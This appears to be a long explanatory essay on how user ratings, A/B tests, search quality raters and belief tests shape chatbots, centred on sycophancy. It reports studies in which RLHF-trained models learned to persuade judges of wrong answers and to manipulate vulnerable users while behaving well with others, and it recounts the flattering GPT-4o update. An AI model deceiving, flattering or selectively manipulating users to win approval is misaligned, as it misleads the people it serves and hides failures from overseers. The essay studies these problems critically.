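Researchers disagree about how strong that taste is in the data that companies train on. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public set of answer pairs from which crowdworkers had picked the better answer. They described each pair by 23 features and used a Bayesian logistic regression to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

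Unlike that analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. The researchers had a model label the validity of each claim a user made and place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 test cases. The researchers applied this method to HH-RLHF, to votes from Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a set of choices by people in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

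| Claims by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. The two answers were usually equally agreeable, and much of the preference comes from cases in which the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter because people generally prefer agreement.

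The Chatbot Arena column is less reassuring. Its voters preferred agreement most when the user's moral or personal claim was invalid, and their overall preference for it doubled from low-stakes questions (7.8 points) to high-stakes ones (16.3). Chatbot Arena is also the closest of the three sets to a thumbs-up in a real product, since its voters ask their own questions and aren't accountable to anyone for their votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even if most users in the data are right, a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

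Replacing the human raters with a model doesn't necessarily remove the pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.2 3B on scores from an automated judge. The trained model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness than when the instructions downplayed those values. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect. Among values picked at random, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it.

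### More convincing, and more manipulative

If people reward answers that seem correct, training on their approval could make a model better at seeming correct. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using question answering and programming tasks where they could check the answers automatically. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the third step of the loop. People recruited from universities and the freelancing site Upwork judged whether the model's answers were right, including answers from before and after this training.

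The researchers compared how often the answers were correct with how often people approved them. They also measured how often people accepted wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training so that they compared the same questions. They report that training made the model more persuasive in both kinds of task without a matching gain in correctness.

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training. Before training, people approve 40 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. After training, they approve 42 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The company sees approval rise from 55% to 69%, while accuracy stays at 50%.

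Those judges were trying to find the right answer. Ordinary users may rate a response for other reasons, and some are easier to influence than others. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

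Behavior like this is hard to catch. A tester who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, and the behavior would barely change average scores. The experiment used simulated users, and real systems combine thumbs ratings with other rewards, so it shows that such training can produce this behavior but not how often it does.

### The GPT-4o update

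The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

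OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, describes an update that combined several changes, including to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made the shift towards sycophancy worse.

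Neither account describes a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed to the sycophancy. Memory may have contributed too. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found that putting a user profile directly before the question raised wrongful agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models.

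The new version generally did well on OpenAI's sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and launched it. It later called this "the wrong call". User feedback was still useful after the launch, as one of the signals OpenAI was watching when it noticed the problem two days later.

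Later news reports gave return visits a larger role in the story. According to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report in Khaleej Times, engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them down to the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Screening for ability first is sensible, but the remaining versions differ little in what they know, so an A/B test among them will select mainly for appeal, as in the invented model.

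The accounts also differ on what warnings OpenAI received. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the Times, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and that the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for its report.

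OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but that measure, like retention, misses errors that users never notice.

The tests for sycophancy seem to have done more. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5, the successor model, cut sycophancy by more than two thirds. It also cites outside researchers who found later versions safer than GPT-4o or less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs.

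When OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o, in August 2025, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. It withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, by which time 13 lawsuits alleged that the company was responsible for suicides, breakdowns and other harm among ChatGPT users. One man, though, told reporters that the model had talked him out of suicide. Before the withdrawal, in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT worried that GPT-5, a less agreeable model, didn't connect with users emotionally, The Decoder reports. The company also wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year, which again put pressure on the less agreeable model.

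### Training for warmth

Training can reduce a chatbot's accuracy even when it uses no user ratings. A company might learn from surveys that people like friendly chatbots, then train its own to be friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effect of such training on five models, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and the facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten replies.

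Before this training the models got between 4% and 35% of test questions wrong, depending on the task. Afterwards their error rate was higher on every task:

| Test | Increase in error rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| General knowledge | 4.9 |

The average increase was 7.4 points, below the range of 10 to 30 given in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question, and almost 12 when the user mentioned feeling sad.

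To check whether any retraining would have raised error rates, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than before to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter replies, but that explained little of their increase in errors. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company relying on such tests could have missed the increase.

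These results cast some doubt on whether a chatbot could keep its ratings by disagreeing kindly. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people forgave much of the criticism in replies written like a close friend's, but the researchers had made sure the replies were critical. A model that learns warmth from examples also seems to learn to give way, perhaps because warm people often do so in its original training text. Ibrahim and colleagues don't claim that every method of adding warmth has this effect. They suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, though they haven't tested this. Commercial developers may also have better methods than the simple one in this study.

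### Thumbs data from Claude

Neither the warmth experiment nor the simulated users can show what real people reward when a chatbot misleads them. Some of the best evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to look for conversations that could lead users in any of three directions:

- They might form distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirms that the government is plotting against them.
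- They might hand over their moral judgment, for example by asking Claude whether they are good people and accepting the verdict.
- They might hand over personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a partner that Claude has scripted.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude usually created this risk by validating what users already believed, and seldom by inventing things.

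Sharma and colleagues studied ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-ups was above the overall average in conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. It was also above average where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for instance by thanking Claude for opening their eyes. But it was well below average where users showed signs of having acted on someone else's judgment or words. Many of those users had expressed regret, for instance about sending a message Claude had drafted.

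This contrast matches the weight-guessing experiment, in which people rated wrong advisers lower only if they learned about the errors. Someone who has sent a message that wasn't really hers may find out within minutes, when she reads the reply, but someone who believes a conspiracy theory gets no similar reply to show her the mistake.

The data has serious limits. Each thumbs rating in this sample applies to a whole conversation, not to the harmful reply, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who seek confirmation of a theory may be generous raters whatever the chatbot tells them. Sharma and colleagues did find the same pattern across all subject areas, so a tendency to rate personal conversations higher than technical ones can't fully explain it. The model sometimes misclassified conversations, and it classified each one separately, so it would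 have missed any regret that came later. The users were also self-selected, and all of them used one company's product.

A reward model doesn't necessarily favour every kind of reply that users give a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into misleading replies of this kind and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then used a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, to choose the best answer. Selecting from more answers didn't lower the rate of such replies or raise it much. The grader was noisy and the prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that ordinary preference training wouldn't remove the problem.

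## Trained raters working to written guidelines

Users' ratings miss errors partly because nobody expects users to check answers. A company can instead pay people to judge answers against written instructions. Google has done this for its search engine since at least 2008, when a copy of its instructions leaked. The current edition, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), is public and 182 pages long.

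### The raters and their task

*Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) cites a Google overview from November 2023 that counted about 16,000 raters, 7,000 of them in North America. All work for outside vendors. Before they start, they have to read the guidelines and take a test on them.

Google wants raters who know the guidelines and have used the web as ordinary users in their own country and language, but it doesn't ask for specialists. Raters have to set aside their own tastes, politics and religion and judge on behalf of the people in their country.

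A typical task gives the rater a query, the language and country it came from, and a result. She works out what the searcher probably wanted, looks at the page, and scores it on one or both of two scales. Needs Met is about how well the result serves the person who typed the query:

| Grade | When a rater gives it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | Almost everyone who typed the query wants this one specific result |
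| Highly Meets | The result is very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | The result is helpful for a reasonable reading |
| Slightly Meets | The result is less helpful, or helps only with an unlikely reading |
| Fails to Meet | The result is useless to almost everyone |

Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, whatever the query. It runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with half-steps in between. A good page can get a low Needs Met rating. In one of Google's examples, a page about an obscure 1984 film called *Hot Dog* gets only Slightly Meets for the query "hot dog", because hardly anyone who types that wants the film.

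### How raters judge a page

For Page Quality, the rater works through three steps:

1. She decides what the page is for. If its purpose is harmful, or the page hides its true purpose, it gets Lowest.
2. She checks whether the page could harm people, and whether it is untrustworthy or spam. Any of these also means Lowest.
3. If the page passes, she grades it on its content, on the reputation of the site and the author, and on experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust.

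Google abbreviates the last four criteria to E-E-A-T and treats trust as the most important. A product review rates higher for experience if the reviewer has used the product, and advice on rewiring a house rates higher for expertise if an electrician wrote it. Neither quality makes up for a page being untrustworthy. Google's example is a financial scam by someone highly experienced and skilled at running scams.

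Raters judge the content itself on effort, originality, skill and accuracy. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* quotes Google's new advice to website owners, which lists the same four. Accuracy matters most on what Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could seriously damage someone's health, finances or safety, or society at large. To identify these topics, raters ask whether a careful person would consult experts to avoid harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly belong in this group, how often to replace a toothbrush is a borderline case, and how often to wash jeans falls outside it.

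On these topics a page has to agree with well-established expert consensus. A sincere forum discussion of people's experiences coping with liver cancer treatment can still earn a high grade, but information about life expectancy under different treatments should come from experts.

### A medical query, rated and clicked

In a hypothetical example, someone searches for "can i take st johns wort with the pill". St John's wort is a herbal remedy for low mood, and it can make the contraceptive pill less effective. The search returns three results. A national health service warns against the combination in two dry sentences. A supplement shop claims in a friendly, well-written article that the herb is safe with the pill because it is natural. On a forum, a woman writes that she took both for a year without trouble.

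The rater first decides that the searcher wants to know whether the combination is safe. A wrong answer could lead to an unwanted pregnancy, and a careful person would ask a pharmacist, so the strictest standards apply. The shop's article contradicts expert consensus in a way that could cause harm, so the rater gives it the Lowest rating at the second step, however well it is written.

Next she checks each site's reputation by searching for its name and excluding its own pages. She finds doctors who recommend the health service, and rates its page Highest. She rates the forum post Low. It is honest, but one woman's luck is weak evidence of the risk to anyone else.

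For Needs Met, the health service gets Highly Meets. Google tells raters to be sparing with Fully Meets, and this searcher may also want to know what to do if she has already taken both. The shop's answer is wrong and the forum post doesn't answer the question, so both get Fails to Meet. The clicks might look quite different:

| Result | Page Quality | Needs Met | Clicks per 1,000 searches | Average time on the page |
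|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health service | Highest | Highly Meets | 240 | 35 seconds |
| Supplement shop | Lowest | Fails to Meet | 390 | 2 minutes |
| Forum post | Low | Fails to Meet | 210 | 3 minutes |

The shop's result gets the most clicks, and searchers spend the most time on the forum. Some searchers read the health service's warning on the results page and didn't need to click. Others were already taking both and preferred the page that told them not to worry. If one of them becomes pregnant months later, she probably won't connect it with a search result, and Google's logs won't show the connection.

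These click figures are invented to suit the argument. Many real searchers would recognize the health service and choose it, and then clicks would match the raters' judgments. The two should also match for a query such as "amazon", where the searcher knows which page she wants and can tell at once whether she got it.

### Judging changes and ranking pages

The rater's verdict would not push the shop's article down the results. Google tells raters that no single rating can change a page's position, and that people could never rate every page on the web anyway. It uses the ratings mainly to judge changes to the search engine. In a common test, a rater sees the current results next to those from a version Google is trying out, and decides which set matches the query better.

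Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, described the scoring in his October 2023 testimony in *United States v. Google*, the government's antitrust case. As Rijo recounts, Google combines the ratings of individual results into a score for each query, then combines the scores for a sample of queries into one number from 0 to 100, called information satisfaction. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower this number by about half a point. Most changes that engineers test presumably affect it far less.

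Google also tells raters that their work helps to improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results", and Rijo reports that court records show Google's ranking systems learn partly from ratings. This is much like training a reward model, so the shop's article could drop in the rankings because raters gave similar articles low ratings.

Google's statement that ratings don't directly affect a page's position is therefore compatible with the court records, but readers could easily take it to mean that ratings have no effect on ranking at all. John Mueller of Google wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable replied that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank.

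A mistake that raters all tend to make can do more harm if ranking systems learn from their ratings. If raters only judged changes, the mistake would affect which changes Google released. A ranking system that learns from the ratings can learn the mistake and apply it to billions of pages. It may also imitate the raters imperfectly, as reward models do.

### Whether raters are independent of clicks

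A rater judges the result in front of her without using click data, and Google tells her to ignore a site's traffic statistics because they aren't evidence of its reputation.

Google's decisions based on the ratings are less independent of user behavior than the ratings themselves. According to Google figures that Rijo quotes, the company ran 719,326 search quality tests, 124,942 side-by-side experiments and 16,871 live traffic experiments in 2023, which together led to 4,781 launches. Live traffic experiments record what real users do, so user behavior is also part of the evidence for a launch, and the totals don't show which evidence Google favors when raters and users disagree. Search companies also like to train their systems on clicks, so a ranking system that learns from ratings may well learn from clicks too.

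Raters are also estimating satisfaction. The Needs Met rating depends on how helpful and satisfying a result would be to the people searching, and when Google published the full guidelines in 2015, its employee Mimi Underwood said that they reflect "what Google thinks search users want". That is the right standard for many queries, such as a search for cute baby animal pictures, which has no correct answer. For factual queries, a result must also be accurate to earn Highly Meets, however satisfying it is. Google couldn't impose that condition by counting clicks. For these queries, the rater is in effect estimating how satisfied searchers would be if they knew which answers were wrong.

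### What raters can see

Google requires raters to research a website's reputation for every Page Quality rating, because a page can look good and still belong to a scam. Users seldom report on reputation. One of Google's examples is a shop selling children's jungle gyms, whose website looks fine. A rater who searches for the shop's name finds a news article about financial fraud and many reviews by people who paid and received nothing. A user who spends ten minutes on the site choosing a jungle gym looks satisfied in the logs. She may discover the fraud weeks later and complain on another site, but her complaint won't appear in those logs.

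Raters can also catch harm to a minority of users that an average would hide. Google tells its raters to treat a page as harmful if there is a reasonable possibility that it would harm the most vulnerable people who see it, even if it would not harm most visitors. A rater following that rule would mark down a chatbot like Williams and Carroll's, which manipulated only its few vulnerable users, but only if the rater saw one of those conversations.

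### What raters miss

Ordinary users are good judges of what other users want, but not of specialist facts. The rater of the contraceptive question could find the consensus in a minute because many health services publish it. If the question had been about adjusting the dose of a rare drug for a patient with kidney disease, she might have found only two technical papers that she couldn't follow. Google tells raters to spend a few minutes examining a page's main content, and that isn't enough time to learn pharmacology. She would probably rely on the site's reputation, so she could miss a wrong figure on a famous hospital's website.

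Raters who rely on consensus will also mark down someone who is right when most experts are wrong. This is a reasonable tradeoff, since people who contradict medical experts are mostly mistaken. But the raters are then measuring agreement with the best available authority, which is a proxy for truth.

Raters probably share users' preference for easy-to-read text, and Google's Needs Met rating explicitly rewards it. Google lists ease of understanding among the qualities of a Highly Meets result, while a Moderately Meets result may be slightly harder to follow. In one example, a user wants to know which county Monmouth, Illinois, is in. One page gives a trustworthy and accurate answer, but only in passing, so the reader has to infer it, and the page is rated Slightly Meets.

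That preference is fair to the searcher, who wanted a quick fact, but it could spill over into judgments of accuracy, much as an assertive tone seems to have swayed Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers. Google's raters get far more training, but a good impression can still influence them.

Hiring more raters doesn't solve this problem. As an invented example, suppose each rating misses a result's true worth by about 20 points out of 100, at random. If Google averages 10,000 ratings, the random errors nearly cancel out, and the average is off by only about 20 ÷ √10,000 = 0.2 points. But suppose raters also give very fluent pages 5 points too many. If a proposed change replaces plain pages with very fluent ones of the same worth in a tenth of all results, the score rises by 0.5 points, about as much as Nayak thought Wikipedia was worth, although users are no better off. Averaging a million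 ratings would make Google more confident in this false gain without removing it.

Random disagreement between raters is also a problem. Dewan, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation*, point out that human evaluations are hard to reproduce, and that results from different rounds often aren't comparable because the pool of raters changes. Google accepts some disagreement, allowing a range of grades for one street address query because a map would fully satisfy some searchers but leave others wanting photographs.

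Working conditions may also discourage thorough checking. Raters are contractors who have to apply 182 pages of instructions to a stream of short tasks. Google warns them that some pages may damage their computers and strongly recommends antivirus software. Some tasks involve violent or disturbing pages. Raters have good reason to work carefully enough to keep the job, but less reason to spend half an hour on one doubtful medical claim.

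### Pages built to look trustworthy

The guidelines are public, and website owners who want their pages to rank well study them closely to learn what raters look for. Search Engine Journal's *Google Changed Its Helpful Content Guidelines To Emphasize Good 'Main Content'* advises readers to align their sites with the principles that, in the columnist's view, Google trains its ranking systems to reproduce. Google wants some of this, because fact-checking is useful even when a site does it to please raters.

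But signs of trustworthiness are often easier to fake than trustworthiness is to earn. Inventing a doctor's biography, for example, takes far less time than becoming a doctor. Google's revised advice to site owners lists fake personas, fabricated biographies and misleading bylines as signs of low quality, which suggests that enough sites were using them to cause a problem. An author's biography, like polished prose, is evidence of trustworthiness only if honest sites are more likely to have it than dishonest ones.

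Google's main defense is to tell raters to distrust a site's claims about itself and believe independent sources instead. Planting a favorable newspaper article is much harder than writing an "About us" page, so some people take over an existing reputation. Rijo reports that the January 2025 edition defined two such tactics. Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address, such as a defunct charity's, and filling it with low-value pages that profit from its old reputation. Site reputation abuse means publishing such pages on a respected host website. A rater who looks up either site's reputation will find good reports about somebody else's work.

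Google can correct written guidelines, which it can't do with clicks. When it notices a new trick, it can add it to the guidelines, and the January 2025 edition was 11 pages longer than the one before. But by then the trick has already worked for a while.

### Raters and AI answers

Google has extended its rater guidelines to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* reports that the September 2025 edition included examples of how to rate them, in what Google called a minor update. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the examples seem to mirror earlier ones for featured snippets, passages that Google takes from a web page to answer a question.

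The change may matter more than it sounds. Google tells raters to judge Needs Met by what the result itself shows when most searchers wouldn't click further, but Page Quality always concerns the page behind the result. If raters treat AI Overviews the same way, the summary itself gets no Page Quality grade. It has no author or history to look up, so the research that exposed the jungle-gym shop can cover only the pages the summary links to. Liu, Zhang and Liang found that such links often don't support the text beside them. Raters still have to check the facts before giving the highest grade, but they do so with little help from the source's reputation, and the text they are checking is nearly always fluent.

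### Language models as raters

Language models are cheaper than people and can read more, so researchers have tried using them as raters. A model can also take account of the searcher's circumstances. Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* that hired raters suffer from a "situational disconnect", because they see a query and a page but don't know what the searcher was trying to do. They cite earlier research that found only a weak correlation between scores based on hired raters' relevance judgments and user satisfaction.

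Wang and colleagues' system gives a language model the searcher's goal, the pages she clicked, and how long she spent reading each one. The model first picks out any pages that deserve the top grade of 4, then picks the 3s and then the 2s from those remaining, and gives the rest a 1. The system runs the model several times for each decision and takes a vote. They report that this predicted the searchers' own judgments of usefulness better than hired raters did.

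Dewan and colleagues had a language model write rules for rating how useful pages are. Given 304 examples from the records of 50 searchers, the model explained what set the useful pages apart and turned its explanations into three draft sets of rules, which the researchers merged by hand. Models that followed the merged rules predicted usefulness better than earlier methods. The rules use a searcher's stated satisfaction only as supporting evidence. To avoid bias, they exclude it in exceptional cases, such as when a highly relevant page turns out to be of little use.

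Neither system replaces a rater who checks the truth, because both count as accurate when they agree with the searcher, and both judge only pages she clicked. A searcher who read the supplement shop's article and left reassured would call it very useful. A model that predicted her verdict perfectly would give the article the top grade, and it would not grade the health service's page if she had skipped it. Unlike Google's raters, these models use clicks and reading time as part of their evidence.

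Models don't always predict satisfaction well, either. For *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) built a research assistant that writes cited reports tailored to each user's interests. In tests with simulated users and model judges, it did better than its competitors on most measures of report quality. The researchers then interviewed 21 people for 90 minutes each while they used it. These users found 73% of its output satisfactory, but the interviews revealed nine kinds of error that the automated tests had missed, such as overstating how much a user knew.

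Balepur and colleagues then asked model judges to predict the users' ratings. The judges never beat a majority-class baseline, which always guesses the most common rating. If 73% of outputs are satisfactory, that baseline is right 73% of the time. The study was small and concerned personal relevance, which is especially hard for anyone but the user to judge.

Model judges can miss faults that users have found, as the one in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study often did. Their poor record at predicting satisfaction would matter little if they were good at spotting false claims, since a judge scoring only accuracy would often disagree with users.

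## Measuring change in users' belief accuracy and calibration

Raters judge an answer, but epistemic benefit depends on what the reader believes afterwards. Someone can read the health service's correct warning about St John's wort and still prefer the supplement shop's version. Measuring the benefit therefore requires testing readers' beliefs before and after they read the answer. Researchers have done this with search engines and chatbots, and their results don't always match what users say about the tools.

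### The procedure

A before-and-after test of beliefs has six steps:

1. Choose claims with settled answers, about half of them true. Keep the list from the tool's developers, who might otherwise tune the tool to the test.
2. Ask each participant how likely each claim is to be true, from 0% to 100%.
3. Assign participants at random to the tool or to a control group, which spends the same time on something else.
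4. Ask everyone about the same claims again.
5. Ask once more some weeks later, since people forget things and a good impression may wear off.
6. Compare the groups' changes in accuracy and in calibration, and report the two separately.

The control group matters because people often give a different answer the second time without having learned anything. This is a particular problem in studies that recruit only people who strongly hold a false belief, since some of them will have rated their belief unusually high the first time and will rate it lower the second time even without the tool. Comparing the tool with an unrelated chat shows whether it is better than nothing, while comparing it with a search engine shows whether it is better than what people would otherwise use.

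*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that random assignment reveals the effect of being given a particular chatbot, not the effect of the conversation that follows. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same rude chatbot will have very different conversations with it. So a researcher can't measure a conversation's effect simply by comparing people who had long conversations with people who had short ones. This limit matters less to a company choosing between two versions of a chatbot, because the company also controls only which version people get.

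Studies should report accuracy and calibration separately because users can become more confident without becoming more accurate. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), which examines political conversations with chatbots, therefore treats changes in knowledge and confidence as separate outcomes.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Tomas's first estimate in the brandy example, 50% for a true claim, scored (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. The 10% he gave after reading the chatbot's reply scored (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81.

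People also get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. Suppose someone thinks a claim is 70% likely to be true. If she says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, or hedges and says 50%, it is 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, Hana judges 200 claims, 100 of them true. She calls half of the claims true and half false, is right on 55% of each half, and says she is 60% sure each time. She then spends an hour with a chatbot that explains things clearly and often agrees with her. She enjoys the conversation and gives it the top rating. When she judges the claims again, she is still right 55% of the time, but now she says she is 80% sure.

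Before: 0.55 × 0.4² + 0.45 × 0.6² = 0.25

After: 0.55 × 0.2² + 0.45 × 0.8² = 0.31

Counting her correct answers would show no change, and her rating would suggest that she had benefited. Only the Brier score shows that she is worse off. To see why it changed, the researcher can group the claims by the probability she gave them and split the score:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

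- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of claims in that group that are true. It measures calibration, and despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between the share of true claims in each group and the share of true claims overall. It is high when a person can tell true claims from false ones.
- Uncertainty is the overall share of true claims multiplied by the overall share of false ones. It depends on the claims and not on the person.

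Larger groups count for more in both averages. The table compares Hana with two other invented people who judge the same claims:

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana before (60% sure, 55% right) | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hana after (80% sure, 55% right) | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Someone who says 50% to everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
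| An expert (90% sure, 90% right) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The chatbot changed only Hana's reliability. Her ability to tell true claims from false ones is unchanged and close to zero.

Someone who answers 50% to everything, like the guesser in the true-or-false quiz, is perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution, because her answers don't separate true claims from false ones. If a company judged a chatbot by calibration alone, one that taught its users to answer 50% to every question would get a perfect score. It would even improve Hana's Brier score, from 0.31 to 0.25. Losing her false confidence would be a real gain, much like that of the people who saw random triples in the number puzzle, but she still couldn't tell which claims were true.

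Few of the experiments that follow report this much detail. Most ask people to rate their agreement with a claim on a 7- or 100-point scale, then test whether agreement moved towards the truth. This measures belief accuracy well enough but provides little information about calibration.

### Looking up suspicious news

Media literacy courses often tell people to look up doubtful stories online. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*. According to Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it*, they asked 3,006 people to judge the accuracy of recently published news stories and encouraged some to search online first. The searchers were 19% more likely to rate false stories as true. Four repeat experiments gave consistent results.

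The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality information. This suggests that the poor results caused the effect, though not conclusively, because the researchers assigned people to search but didn't control which results they saw. People whose queries bring up poor sources may also be easier to mislead.

Aslett and colleagues report that searching also raised belief in true stories from low-quality sources, while the evidence for true stories from mainstream sources was inconsistent. So part of the effect of searching was to make people more likely to believe stories in general. Searching might have looked helpful in an experiment with only true stories, so a belief test needs to include false claims too.

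In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, searching helped people spot errors, probably because the questions concerned old falsehoods that many reliable pages correct. For a false story published this week, a search may find few reliable pages and several copies of the story. Searching seems to help when the truth is already online and easy to find, and users' opinions of the search engine wouldn't show whether the truth was easy to find.

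### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiments of this kind are in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people whose ratings were above 50.

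The researchers then assigned 60% of them to a three-round chat in which the model tried to refute the theory, starting from the person's own evidence. The rest chatted with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The conversations took 8.4 minutes on average. Everyone then rated the same sentence again.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
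| Fall in belief after the debunking chat | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Fall in belief after the unrelated chat | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Difference between the groups, in points out of 100 | 16.8 | 12.3 |

The small falls in the control groups are the drift that a study without a control would have credited to the chatbot.

In Study 1, Costello and colleagues asked participants about their beliefs again 10 days and two months after the chat, and found no significant change from the end of the chat. About 14% of participants didn't come back. Even if all of them had returned to their old beliefs, the chat would still have lowered belief by 12.7 points more than the control did. Participants also became slightly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories that the chatbot hadn't mentioned.

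Almost all the theories were false, so nearly any fall in belief counted as a gain in accuracy. The measure therefore can't easily distinguish a person who has learned to weigh evidence from one who has learned to doubt everything. As one check, a professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the model's replies to be true and one misleading. A second check used the 1.2% of participants who had named a real conspiracy, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The chats did not significantly reduce their belief, which is encouraging, but there were so few of them that the estimate ranges from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52.

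Some participants thanked the chatbot. One called it "extremely helpful in my conclusion" about whether the Illuminati were real, but didn't make clear what that conclusion was. A thumbs-up is ambiguous in the same way, unlike a rating on the belief scale.

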